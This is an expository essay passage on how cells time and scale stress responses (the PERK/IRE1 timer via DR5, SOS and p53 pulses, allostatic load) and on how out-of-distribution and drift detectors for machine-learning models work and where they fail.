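The same experiments revealed a slower signal. ATF4 switches on the gene for CHOP, a protein that promotes cell death when it builds up. (CHOP is unrelated to CHIP, which marks misfolded chains for destruction.) CHOP kept accumulating for as long as the light stayed on, and did so faster in brighter light. Batjargal and colleagues conclude that the cell adds up stress over time. They also cite the CHOP levels produced by a smooth gradient of light across a dish, which fitted a quadratic curve. That is weaker evidence than the steady accumulation, because under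 constant light, a sum over a given time should be directly proportional to brightness.

GADD34 also leaves a kind of memory that makes a cell less able to slow its protein production again soon after a long period of stress. After a long exposure to light and a short rest, cells produced much less phosphorylated eIF2 in response to a ten-minute flash than rested cells did. Most cells needed more than 12 hours to regain their full response. In the researchers' model, this happens because leftover GADD34 removes the phosphate almost as fast as PKR adds it.

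Restarting protein production is also risky if the ER has not recovered, because the new chains add to its load. Hicks and colleagues describe experiments in mouse cells that looked for the genes ATF4 and CHOP bind. The two proteins did not bind genes that directly promote apoptosis, but they did increase the activity of genes for making protein. On this evidence, CHOP kills indirectly, by increasing protein production in a damaged cell. Blocking the removal of phosphate from eIF2 can weaken the signals for death, which fits this account. Other work, mostly in human cells, suggests a more direct route.

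### A timer built from two opposing signals

The direct route uses death receptor 5 (DR5), a protein that triggers apoptosis when many copies cluster together. DR5 usually sits on the cell surface, where a signalling protein called TRAIL makes it cluster. The clusters activate caspase-8, one of a family of enzymes that dismantle the cell by cutting up its proteins.

The first clue to the timer was that IRE1 shuts down under lasting stress while PERK stays active. This pattern could have been a cause of cell death or only a sign of it. *Divergent Effects of PERK and IRE1 Signaling on Cell Viability* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2009) tested this with two lines of engineered human kidney cells. One line had a version of PERK that a drug could activate, and the other had a version of IRE1 that responded to a different drug. Neither drug caused misfolding, and each activated only its own sensor.

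Up to two days of PERK activity left far fewer cells than in untreated cultures, and the survivors showed a chemical marker of apoptosis. The same duration of IRE1 activity increased the number of cells and produced no such marker. A further mutation that disabled IRE1 removed this benefit. All the cells that could still multiply in the PERK-activating drug had lost the engineered PERK gene.

These results show that lasting PERK activity can kill cells, but they don't show how. Batjargal and colleagues saw no significant cell death after using light to activate PKR for more than 16 hours, even though PKR and PERK act on the same target. GADD34 may explain the difference. In the light experiments, it brought phosphorylated eIF2 back down within hours, but the drug in the 2009 experiments overpowered it, so protein production could have stayed low for much longer. Lin and colleagues suggest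 two possible causes of death, a lack of essential proteins and a build-up of CHOP. Batjargal and colleagues add that their tumour cells may resist apoptosis, or that death may require real damage.

*Opposing unfolded-protein-response signals converge on death receptor 5 to control apoptosis* (Lu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2014) identified DR5 as the point where the two signals meet. In cells under ER stress, PERK raised CHOP, which increased production of DR5's messenger RNA. IRE1 destroyed that RNA for a time, but when the stress persisted, DR5 built up inside the cell and activated caspase-8 without needing TRAIL.

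A single equation shows why this arrangement works as a timer. Let *m* be the amount of DR5 messenger RNA, *s* the rate at which the cell makes it, δ the rate of its normal breakdown and *r* the extra breakdown caused by IRE1:

d*m*/d*t* = *s* − (δ + *r*)*m*

The amount settles at *m* = *s*/(δ + *r*). Suppose, for illustration, that *s* = 10, δ = 1 and *r* = 9 while IRE1 is active, so *m* = 1. Doubling production raises *m* only to 2, but if IRE1 shuts down and *r* falls to zero, *m* rises to 10. A short burst of stress therefore produces little DR5, even if the burst is intense. If the stress ends while IRE1 is still active, DR5 production soon falls too, because ATF4 and CHOP break down quickly.

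PERK also helps set the length of the delay. Siwecka and colleagues describe work showing that PERK switches IRE1 off through an enzyme, RPAP2, so PERK both raises DR5 and stops IRE1 from holding it down. They report that artificially prolonging IRE1 activity improved survival in kidney cells, while blocking IRE1 in a line of nerve-like tumour cells led to early death.

### A last check before death

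DR5 is normally inactive until something makes it cluster, so researchers needed to explain how it could be activated without TRAIL. Lam, Marsters and colleagues (2020), in *Misfolded proteins bind and activate death receptor 5 to trigger apoptosis*, found that misfolded proteins can activate it themselves. They made human colon cancer cells produce myelin protein zero, a component of the insulation around nerves. Small amounts reached the cell surface normally, but large amounts got stuck inside the cell, and caspase-8 became active after IRE1 activity had declined. Fewer cells died when the researchers reduced the amount of DR5.

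Adding CHOP to unstressed cells raised DR5 to a similar level, but far fewer of these cells died. DR5 is thus necessary for much of the killing in these cells but not enough by itself, which may also help explain why light-activated PKR did not kill cells.

When the researchers pulled the stuck protein out of cells, DR5 and active caspase-8 came with it. In a test tube, a 20-amino-acid piece of the protein bound DR5 and made it cluster, but changing two of those amino acids stopped the binding. In living cells, both versions of the piece disturbed the ER to a similar degree, but the version that could not bind DR5 killed fewer cells. This was the most informative test because it separates the effect of binding from the general effect of stress.

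The binding has a fairly sharp threshold. It reached half its maximum at a concentration of 109 micromolar, with a Hill coefficient of 2.6, a measure of how steeply binding rises with concentration. If *c* is the concentration as a multiple of 109 micromolar, then

bound fraction = *c*^2.6 / (1 + *c*^2.6)

A fourfold rise from *c* = 0.5 to *c* = 2 takes the bound fraction from 14 to 86 per cent. With a coefficient of 1, the same rise would take it only from 33 to 67 per cent. Lam and colleagues point out that DR5 meets misfolded proteins in tiny vesicles between the ER and the Golgi apparatus. In a vesicle 100 nanometres across, 32 molecules are enough to reach 100 micromolar, which sounds high for a misfolded protein.

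This route therefore kills the cell only if DR5 has built up, which takes time, and misfolded proteins are still escaping from the ER. A cell that finishes its repairs late may have plenty of DR5 but few misfolded proteins left to activate it.

### How much depends on DR5?

Biologists disagree about how widely this mechanism applies. In *DR5 and caspase-8 are dispensable in ER stress-induced apoptosis*, Glab and colleagues (2017) deleted the gene for either DR5 or caspase-8 and reported that the cells still died. They then sent their cells to the groups that had proposed the mechanism. In *Confirming a critical role for death receptor 5 and caspase-8 in apoptosis*, Lam, Lawrence and colleagues (2018) stressed the same cells with thapsigargin, a drug that disrupts the ER's calcium supply. They found that deleting DR5 partly protected the cells and deleting caspase-8 protected them almost completely.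 Reducing DR5 for a short time protected the cells better than deleting its gene permanently, so Lam, Lawrence and colleagues suggest that cells without the gene had adapted and found another route to apoptosis. They could not explain why the two groups obtained opposite results for caspase-8.

Adaptation cannot explain all the negative findings. *Involvement of both caspase-8 and Noxa-activated pathways in endoplasmic reticulum stress-induced apoptosis* reports that briefly reducing DR5 or caspase-8 did not prevent death in a breast cancer line. In *RIPK1 promotes death receptor-independent caspase-8-mediated apoptosis under unresolved ER stress conditions*, reducing DR5 did not affect cell death from another ER-stressing drug, although caspase-8 still became active.

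Cell type seems to matter a great deal. Favaro, Both and colleagues (2023), in *Negligible role of TRAIL death receptors in cell death*, deleted the genes for DR5 and a related receptor, DR4, in three lines of B-cell cancer, and ER stress still killed the cells. Deleting the genes for Bax and Bak, two proteins that make holes in the cell's mitochondria, protected the cells in the two lines they tested. Caspase-8 became active only after this damage to the mitochondria, so in these cells its activation resulted from the death process rather than triggering it. But when the same researchers deleted DR5 in a lung cancer line, far fewer cells died. Differences in technique are unlikely to explain the contrast, since both results came from the same laboratory.

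IRE1's role is also less clear-cut than the timer implies. Pelizzari-Raymundo, Maltret and colleagues (2024), in *IRE1 RNase controls CD95-mediated cell death*, found that IRE1 destroys the messenger RNA of a second death receptor, CD95, in brain and breast cancer lines, which would extend its protective role. However, Gawlak-Socka and colleagues describe evidence that prolonged IRE1 activity can promote death by raising the level of another caspase. Most of these experiments used cancer cells and strong drugs, so it is uncertain how often healthy tissue relies on DR5.

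### Damaged DNA: responses in stages and in pulses

Cells also respond to damaged DNA. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the SOS response uses different tools as the damage grows, not just more of the same ones. A protein called LexA normally blocks more than 40 genes by binding to the DNA beside them. When ultraviolet light damages DNA, copying stalls and leaves stretches of single-stranded DNA. Another protein, RecA, coats these stretches and causes LexA to cut itself in two.

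As LexA becomes scarce, it first leaves the genes it binds weakly, including those for enzymes that cut out damaged DNA and replace it accurately. It stays longer on the genes it binds tightly, such as one that stops the cell from dividing and those for DNA polymerase V. This enzyme can copy across damage but makes many mistakes. Polymerase V is delayed further because RecA must help trim one of its parts before it works. Once repair has removed the single-stranded DNA, LexA builds up again and blocks the genes.

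A fall in a single quantity can therefore trigger several steps in order. Suppose LexA covers a fraction *L*/(*L* + *K*) of its sites, where *L* is its concentration and *K* is lower for tighter binding. If *L* falls from 100 to 10, a gene with *K* = 10 goes from 91 per cent blocked to 50 per cent, while one with *K* = 1 only goes from 99 to 91 per cent. The order matters because accurate repair leaves no mutations, whereas error-prone copying can leave permanent ones, though that may still be the better option for a bacterium that would otherwise die.

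In *Precise Temporal Modulation in the Response of the SOS DNA Repair Network in Individual Bacteria*, Friedman and colleagues (2005) followed the activity of SOS genes in individual *E. coli* cells after ultraviolet exposure. The activity came in separate peaks. The number of peaks increased with more damage, while their height levelled off.

In human cells, the protein p53 can halt cell division, promote DNA repair or trigger apoptosis. It also switches on the gene for Mdm2, which marks p53 for destruction. Because this negative feedback is delayed, p53 levels can rise and fall repeatedly. For *Dynamics of the p53-Mdm2 feedback loop in individual cells*, Lahav and colleagues (2004) attached fluorescent labels to both proteins in breast cancer cells and filmed them after exposure to gamma rays. Some cells had no pulses, while others had one, two or more. A higher dose increased the average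 number of pulses but did not change their average height or length. The response looked graded when averaged over many cells, although each cell was producing pulses of a standard size.

*Recurrent initiation* (Batchelor et al., 2008) found that the enzymes that detect DNA damage restart each pulse of p53. The pulses continue only while damage remains, so the cell has a chance to end the response after each one.

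The pattern of p53 over time affects a cell's fate. In *p53 dynamics control cell fate*, Purvis and colleagues (2012) used timed doses of nutlin-3, a drug that stops Mdm2 from binding p53, to turn the p53 pulses that follow gamma radiation into a steady high level. Cells with normal pulses tended to recover and divide again, while many of those with steady p53 entered senescence, a permanent halt to division. The steady level was artificial, but it shows that the height of the signal alone does not determine the result. Ultraviolet light produces a different pattern, a single pulse that becomes higher and longer with the dose.

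Pulses also raise a question about the proportional response to light-activated PKR, because Batjargal and colleagues had to kill and stain their cells to measure them and so could not follow any one cell over time. *Temporal control of the integrated stress response by a stochastic molecular switch* reports that the same network turned on and off repeatedly, and partly at random, in cells with a chronic virus infection. Whether the response is smooth or switch-like may depend on the kind of stress.

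### Why a cell's death can help the body

A damaged cell can harm its neighbours by staying alive. Lam and colleagues suggest that DR5 prevents cells from releasing misfolded proteins or displaying them on their surface, where they could disrupt other cells. A cell with damaged DNA may start a cancer. Apoptosis also limits the harm a cell does as it dies. Fulda, Gorman and colleagues (2010) explain in *Cellular Stress Responses* that the dying cell breaks into fragments that other cells consume, usually without inflammation. In necrosis, a less orderly death, the cell bursts and its contents provoke an immune reaction.

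Still, replacing a cell has a cost, so it makes sense for the body to give repair some time. Call the cost of replacement *R*. Suppose that waiting another hour does harm *w* and gives the cell a chance *q* of recovering. Killing the cell now costs *R*. Waiting costs *w* + (1 − *q*)*R*, because the cell may have to die anyway. Waiting is cheaper when

*w* < *qR*

Early in the response, *q* is high, and slowing production for a few hours does little harm. Making extra chaperones takes more resources, but the cell can stop when it has enough. As repair keeps failing, *q* falls until waiting is no longer worthwhile. With *R* = 100 and *w* = 2, that happens when the chance of recovery drops below 2 per cent. A mechanism that delays death and then checks for misfolded proteins approximates this rule without estimating *q*.

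The best time to switch from repair to death also depends on the tissue. The lining of the gut renews itself every few days, so losing one of its cells does little harm, but the body can hardly replace most nerve cells. If that raises *R* to 1,000, waiting is worthwhile until the chance of recovery falls below 0.2 per cent, and a timer that suits the gut would kill a nerve cell too soon.

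## When do stress responses cause harm?

The slowdown in protein production that PERK triggers can protect a cell for a few hours, but in mice with prion disease it persists and helps kill nerve cells. Prions are misfolded copies of a brain protein, PrP, that make normal copies misfold too. According to *Modulating the unfolded protein response to prevent neurodegeneration and enhance memory*, mice with a fast-moving form of the disease lose synapses, the connections between nerve cells, seven weeks after infection. Their memory fails at eight weeks, protein production drops sharply at nine, nerve cells die at ten, and the mice die around twelve.

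### Responses that stay on

The timing suggests that nerve cells die for lack of new protein, but prions might have caused the shortage and the deaths independently. Halliday, Hughes and Mallucci (2017), in *Fine-tuning PERK signaling for neuroprotection*, describe 2012 experiments that tested this. The researchers used a virus to give infected mice extra GADD34, which removes the phosphate from eIF2 and restarts protein production. Synapses recovered and nerve cells survived, although prions kept accumulating. Salubrinal, a drug that blocks the removal of the phosphate, made the mice die sooner. Much of the harm therefore came from the cells' reaction to the misfolded protein. The reaction can't have started the disease, though, because synapses disappear before protein production drops.

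In neurodegenerative disease, cells seem to make too little GADD34 to end the slowdown in protein synthesis, and it is unclear why. The slowdown may not occur in every form of prion disease. *Chronic neurodegeneration induces type I interferon synthesis via STING* reports no change in eIF2 phosphorylation in mice with a different prion strain.

Drugs can also restart protein production, but tissues differ in how much of the stress response they need. *Partial restoration of protein synthesis rates by the small molecule ISRIB* (Halliday, Radford and colleagues, 2015) compared two such drugs in infected mice. One blocks PERK itself and had fully restored protein production in earlier work. It protected the brain, but after five weeks it had roughly halved the weight of the pancreas, which exports large amounts of protein and relies on PERK to avoid overloading its ER.

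The other drug, ISRIB, leaves PERK active and helps the cell recharge eIF2 despite the phosphate. It raised protein production in the brain from 40 to about 70 per cent of the normal rate and left the pancreas intact. By twelve weeks, all nine untreated mice had confirmed signs of prion disease, but none of the twelve treated mice did. The treated mice lived for 96 days on average, compared with 84 for the untreated mice. The researchers had to kill the treated mice because they had lost a fifth of their weight, which neither prion disease nor pancreatic damage explained. Halliday, Hughes and Mallucci describe similar protection from trazodone, an antidepressant that also only partly restores protein production.

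Two drugs that act on the same target as ISRIB have since failed in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. *Sean M. Healey & AMG Center Announces Topline Results* (Massachusetts General Hospital, 2025) reports that 186 people who received DNL343 did no better in daily function and survival over 24 weeks than 139 who received a placebo. *Sean M. Healey & AMG Center Announces Update in ALS Platform Trial* (Massachusetts General Hospital, 2025) reports the same outcome for fosigotifator at its main dose. At a higher, exploratory dose, arm strength declined 32 per cent more slowly than with a placebo, but this was one of several comparisons and could be due to chance.

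The review *The dual role of ATF4 in neurons* interprets these failures as a sign that suppressing the whole response removes protection that cells need, but the trials don't establish that. If the benefit at the higher dose is real, the main dose may have suppressed the response too little. ALS may also depend less on this response than prion disease does in mice. In animal studies, both drugs that prolong the response and drugs that dampen it have protected nerve cells. Hicks and colleagues suggest that timing and the type of nerve cell may explain why both can help.

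### Responses that fade

The roundworm *C. elegans* loses most of its heat shock response on the first day of adulthood. Labbadia and Morimoto (2015), in *Repression of the Heat Shock Response Is a Programmed Event*, heated worms of different ages to 33 °C for half an hour and measured the activity of their heat shock genes. The response fell by 60 to 70 per cent between 8 and 12 hours into adulthood, just as the worms began to lay eggs. Responses to ER stress and to oxidising chemicals also weakened by the second day. The loss makes the worms more vulnerable. In *Dietary restriction and gonadal signaling differentially regulate post-development quality control functions*, about 75 per cent of worms survived six hours at 37 °C on the first day of adulthood, but only 26 per cent on the second.

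The change is abrupt and the worms' Hsf1 still works, which counts against accumulated damage as the explanation. Hsf1 was as plentiful as before and bound DNA normally in a test tube. Inside the worms, however, only about half as much of it attached to the heat shock genes after heating, apparently because the cells had packed those genes more tightly. Chemical tags associated with inactive genes had doubled or tripled there, after the gene for JMJD-3.1, an enzyme that removes these tags, became 60 per cent less active.

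Worms engineered to make extra JMJD-3.1, an enzyme, kept their stress response and had a median lifespan about 20 per cent longer, but they produced 20 per cent fewer offspring. Labbadia and Morimoto conclude that worms give up stress resistance in favour of reproduction. The evidence for this trade-off is incomplete. The engineered worms had about 30 times the normal level of the enzyme, which might have reduced their fertility in some other way. Worms without working JMJD-3.1 had a weak stress response from the start of adulthood, but they did not have more offspring or shorter lives. They might have fared worse in the wild, where temperatures vary.

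### Responses that the stress overwhelms

Even a healthy response has a maximum. Suppose that proteins misfold at rate *d* and that chaperones repair them at rate *VM*/(*K* + *M*). Here *M* is the amount of misfolded protein, *V* is the top speed of repair, and *K* is the amount at which repair runs at half that speed. When damage and repair balance,

*M* = *Kd* / (*V* − *d*)

With *V* = 10 and *K* = 1, the cell holds 1 unit of misfolded protein at *d* = 5, 9 units at *d* = 9 and 99 units at *d* = 9.9. At *d* = 10 no balance is possible, and misfolded protein accumulates without limit. A small increase in stress therefore does far more harm close to the maximum than under mild stress.

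Disease may have a similar tipping point. Díaz-Villanueva, Díaz-Molina and García-González (2015) explain in *Protein Folding and Mechanisms of Proteostasis* that damage probably becomes widespread only once misfolded proteins overwhelm the cell's defences, after which the first clumps can cause further damage. Severe stress can also lower the maximum, as it does in overheated yeast.

Apoptosis can also fail under severe stress, because it requires energy and working enzymes. Fulda and colleagues note that reactive oxygen molecules, which can build up in a damaged cell, may disable caspases. In *Intracellular adenosine triphosphate (ATP) concentration*, Leist and colleagues (1997) exposed human immune cells to two standard triggers of apoptosis. Cells first drained of ATP died just as quickly, but by necrosis. Giving them glucose, from which they could make ATP, restored apoptosis. Severe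 stress may therefore make cells less able to die without harming their neighbours.

### The wear of repeated activation

Stress responses that succeed each time can still do harm as the wear from them builds up. Researchers have studied this mainly in whole animals, where hormones called glucocorticoids help coordinate the reaction to stress. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term "allostasis" for stability through change. For example, the body may raise its blood pressure before an expected demand instead of holding it constant. In 1993 Bruce McEwen and Eliot Stellar called this wear "allostatic load". According to the review *Allostasis revisited*, they meant the strain of both repeated ups and downs and long periods of raised activity.

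*Allostatic load as a marker of cumulative biological risk* (Seeman et al., 2001) combined ten bodily measurements, including blood pressure and stress hormones, into a score for 1,189 people in their seventies. People with higher scores were more likely to die within seven years. But the score describes the state of the body rather than how often its stress responses have run, so the study can't show that those responses caused the wear on the body.

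McEwen and John Wingfield later redefined allostatic load as an energy budget. Suppose a bird can get 100 units of energy a day and needs 50 to stay alive and 20 for its daily routine. It can manage a storm that uses another 20, but one that uses 40 puts it in deficit, which is type 1 overload, and it may abandon breeding to save itself. If a disturbance uses 20 extra units every day, the bird never runs short, but its stress hormones may stay high and damage its health, which is type 2 overload. In a winter with only 80 units available, even the milder storm causes a deficit.

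The model has weaknesses. *Allostasis revisited* points out that nobody has defined exactly where type 2 overload begins. It also reports that a test in birds tentatively contradicted the prediction that glucocorticoid levels vary with load.

### Tumours and viruses

The heat shock response also protects cells that harm the body. Dai and colleagues found in *Heat shock factor 1 is a powerful multifaceted modifier of carcinogenesis* (2007) that mice without Hsf1 were less prone to tumours from two kinds of cancer-promoting mutation. Human cancer cells in culture also depended much more on Hsf1 to survive and multiply than non-cancerous cells did. Mendillo and colleagues found in *HSF1 drives a transcriptional program distinct from heat shock* (2012) that Hsf1 in highly malignant cells also controls many genes outside the normal heat shock response, so tumours don't simply run that response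 all the time.

This makes Hsf1 a possible target for cancer drugs, but blocking it could have unexpected effects. *Age-dependent heat shock hormesis to HSF-1 deficiency suggests a compensatory mechanism* reports that reducing Hsf1 activity made young adult worms more tolerant of heat, possibly because other defences, including the unfolded protein response, compensated. The paper warns that something similar might happen during cancer treatment.

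Viruses need the cell to keep making protein, so the slowdown hinders them. Herpesviruses also make large amounts of their own surface proteins, which probably stresses the ER. *Herpesviruses and the Unfolded Protein Response* (Johnston and McCormick, 2019) suggests that these viruses have evolved ways to manage the cell's reaction. For example, part of the herpes simplex virus 1 protein ICP34.5 resembles GADD34. In 1997, He, Gross and Roizman showed that ICP34.5 recruits the same enzyme as GADD34 to remove the phosphate from eIF2.

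Human cytomegalovirus, another herpesvirus, keeps some parts of the response and suppresses others. *Human cytomegalovirus infection activates and regulates the unfolded protein response* (Isler, Skalet and Alwine, 2005) reports that infection activated PERK but produced too little phosphorylated eIF2 to slow protein production. The cells still made ATF4, which switches on genes that may help the virus. The virus also suppressed ATF6 while activating some of the chaperone genes that ATF6 normally controls. It therefore gained folding capacity without slowing protein production.

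### Why evolution tolerates false alarms

Some responses that seem wasteful make sense because missing a real threat would do much more harm than a false alarm. In *The smoke detector principle* (2001), the American psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argues that natural selection has shaped defences such as vomiting and panic to work like smoke detectors. People put up with a detector that reacts to burnt toast because one that missed a fire would be far worse.

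Suppose a response costs 1 and prevents a harm of 100. If the chance of a threat is *p*, responding costs 1 and doing nothing costs 100*p* on average. Responding pays when

1 < 100*p*, or *p* > 1%

Of the alarms raised exactly at that threshold, 99 in 100 are false. The share across all alarms is lower because some cues indicate a higher chance of a threat. If that chance averages 10 per cent, 90 alarms in 100 are false.

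A graded response makes false alarms cheaper. Suppose a response of size *x* costs *x* and reduces the harm from 100 to 100/(1 + *x*). The expected total, *x* + 100*p*/(1 + *x*), is lowest when

*x* = 10√*p* − 1

The threshold is still 1 per cent, but the best response has size 1 when the chance of a threat is 4 per cent, size 4 at 25 per cent and size 9 when the threat is certain. Most false alarms would then trigger only a small response.

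Frequent false alarms are not worthwhile when the response itself does a lot of harm. If a response does half as much harm as the threat it prevents, it is worthwhile only when the threat is more likely than not. The harm can also grow while a response is running, as it does in the nerve cells of prion-infected mice, so the right threshold for starting a response may be wrong for continuing it. Natural selection acts on harm only through its effect on reproduction, so it does little to prevent harm in old age.

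Frequent responses raise the threshold for responding if each one does more harm than the last, but not if they all do the same harm. Suppose the first response in a series does 1 unit of harm, and wear raises this to 2 for the second, 3 for the third, and so on. If a response prevents 100 units of harm when the threat is real, the tenth is worthwhile only if the chance of a threat exceeds 10 per cent. Ten responses also do 55 units of harm in total, instead of the 10 they would do without wear. Even the first should have a threshold above 1 per cent, because it makes the later ones more harmful.

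Correlated false alarms are dangerous even when each does little harm by itself. Suppose each of 100 cells has a 1 per cent chance of killing itself by mistake during a fever. On average, one cell dies. If the cells react independently, the chance of losing ten or more is less than one in ten million. If they all react to the same misleading signal, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing all 100. A self-destruction threshold that suits a single cell can therefore be far too low for the tissue.

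## Can a model detect that its inputs have changed?

Software can often detect that an input looks unlike a model's training data, and it can more reliably detect a change across many inputs. Neither kind of detection shows whether the model's answers have become worse, which is closer to what a cell's main stress sensor registers.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs go unflagged. They report the miss rate, the share of OOD inputs that also go unflagged. They also report the AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

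### Four kinds of score

Many detectors use numbers that a classifier computes anyway. The classifier turns its input into internal features, a list of numbers describing it, and then into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities:

*p*(class) = e^(logit of that class) / sum of e^(logit) over all classes

Suppose the office classifier gives logits of 8, 2 and 1 to "closed up", "windows open" and "sun-heated". The largest probability is then 99.7 per cent. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed flagging inputs whose largest probability is low. They also used this probability to find wrong answers on familiar inputs, but warned that on its own it is a misleading measure of confidence.

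Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4, −2 and −3 also give 99.7 per cent, although every class has a lower score. The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

energy = −log(sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

The energy is −8.0 for the higher set of logits and −4.0 for the lower set, and a higher energy indicates a less familiar input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a classifier of small photographs. The largest probability was 1.0 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD datasets, using energy instead of the largest probability cut the average miss rate from 51 to 33 per cent, but the AUROC for pictures of textures worsened from 0.885 to 0.852.

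A third approach, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest class. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies:

distance² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

*z* is the input's feature vector, μ is the average vector for the class, and Σ describes how the features vary, separately and together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each feature's difference from the average by that feature's spread, squares the results and adds them up. If two features have spreads of 1 and 3, an input that is 4 units from the average on the first feature alone has a squared distance of 16, while one that is 6 units away on the second alone has a squared distance of 4. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) improves the method by first scaling every feature vector to the same length, because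 the original tended to miss OOD inputs with short feature vectors.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Their disagreement can also serve as a score:

disagreement = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction, and an even split between two classes has 1 bit of it. An ensemble's total entropy is the entropy of its models' averaged prediction. Subtracting the models' average individual entropy from this total gives their disagreement, which separates conflict between models from ambiguity in the input. If two models both predict an even split, the disagreement is zero. If each is 99 per cent sure of a different class, the averaged prediction is still an even split, but each model's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. In *Out-of-Distribution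 Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025), an ensemble scored by its total entropy raised false alarms along the border between pavement and vegetation, where labels are ambiguous, and missed a placard entirely.

### How well the scores work

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares several scores on ResNet50, an older image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs. The table gives miss rates on three sets of pictures that differ clearly from those classes.

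| Score | Plants (iNaturalist) | Textures | Mixed photographs (OpenImage-O) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 43% | 61% | 50% | 51% |
| Energy | 31% | 46% | 38% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74% | 43% | 72% | 63% |

Mahalanobis distance was the best of the three on textures and the worst elsewhere, so the right choice depends on the kind of input the model receives. Inputs that resemble the training classes (near-OOD) are usually harder to detect than those that don't (far-OOD). *AOE* (2026) reports that, for a classifier with 10 classes, a detector using the largest class probability missed 48 per cent of near-OOD images and 32 per cent of far-OOD images. But with 100 classes, it missed 55 per cent of near-OOD images and 59 per cent of far-OOD images. A detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which compares pictures with written labels,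 missed 61 per cent of a near-OOD set and 18 per cent of textures.

Newer classifiers do much better on easy cases. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) paired one of them, EVA02-L, with 21 detectors. The best detector for each test set missed 1.2 per cent of plants, 21 per cent of textures and 65 per cent of a new set that the researchers built. A user who has to choose one detector in advance would usually do worse.

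The new set consists of images mislabelled in ImageNet. One picture labelled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, a fish that is not among the 1,000 classes. Annotators checked 2,597 doubtful images and kept 655 that clearly belonged outside those classes. Because these images were collected in the same way as the images of known classes, a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style, as it might with pictures from another source.

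Some reported progress also comes from how researchers test detectors. Developers may fit a detector using sample OOD images and then test it on other images from the same dataset. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) instead held back the whole test dataset during fitting. For classifiers with 100 classes, a simple detector fitted to the internal features had an AUROC of 0.945 under the usual procedure but 0.747 on datasets it had not seen. A score that required no fitting to OOD data reached 0.808. The fitted detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results in this way.

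A faulty test can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated why a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, on a set of scanned documents. The memos that were supposed to be a new class had been in the training data. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

### Many weak signals

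A run of inputs can reveal a shift even when no single input looks suspicious. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes an outlier as one OOD input and drift as a sequence of them. But a shift can also consist of familiar inputs in an unfamiliar mix. A roof reading of 12 °C was ordinary on an August night, but two weeks of readings almost all near 12 °C, day and night, would be unlike anything in the office model's training data. A detector that examines one reading at a time would flag none of them.

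Averaging scores over many inputs also makes small shifts detectable. Suppose a novelty score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar inputs, and a shift raises the average to 0.2. A threshold that passes 95 per cent of familiar inputs flags only about 7 per cent of shifted ones. The average of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, which is 0.05 for 400 inputs. The shift is four times that, so a test on the average with the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate detects it 99 per cent of the time.

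A running total avoids having to choose a fixed number of inputs. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced one, now known as CUSUM, in 1954:

new total = max(0, old total + score − *k*)

With *k* = 0.1, familiar inputs tend to pull the total back towards zero, while shifted inputs raise it by 0.1 each on average. If the scores follow a bell curve and the alarm sounds at a total of 20, it will detect the shift after about 160 inputs and give a false alarm roughly once every 3,200 inputs. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. A stressed cell also adds up a signal over time as CHOP accumulates, and an alarm could add up an AI agent's actions in a similar way.

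These calculations assume independent inputs. Roof readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical, so 400 of them contain far less information than 400 from different days. The comparison also has to allow for normal cycles, or the office system would report a shift every night. With a very large sample, such as 40,000 inputs, the test above would detect a shift a tenth the size of what it can detect with 400, and a shift that small might have no practical effect.

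### What theory rules out

A detector trained only on familiar data has to make assumptions about everything else. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, investigated when such a detector can approach the best possible performance as its training set grows. They require this to hold for every combination of familiar and OOD data in a given range. If α is the share of OOD inputs in use, learning is possible only if

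lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on OOD inputs

A single detector must therefore be able to do as well as possible on familiar and OOD inputs at once. Overlap between the two can make that impossible. Suppose that 12 °C accounts for 20 per cent of familiar readings and 50 per cent of OOD readings, and that all other readings are easy to separate. If α is the share of inputs that are OOD, accepting 12 °C as familiar causes errors on 0.5α of all inputs, while flagging it as OOD causes errors on 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better only if α is below about 29 per cent. The training data contain no information about α, so no algorithm can choose correctly for every value of α.

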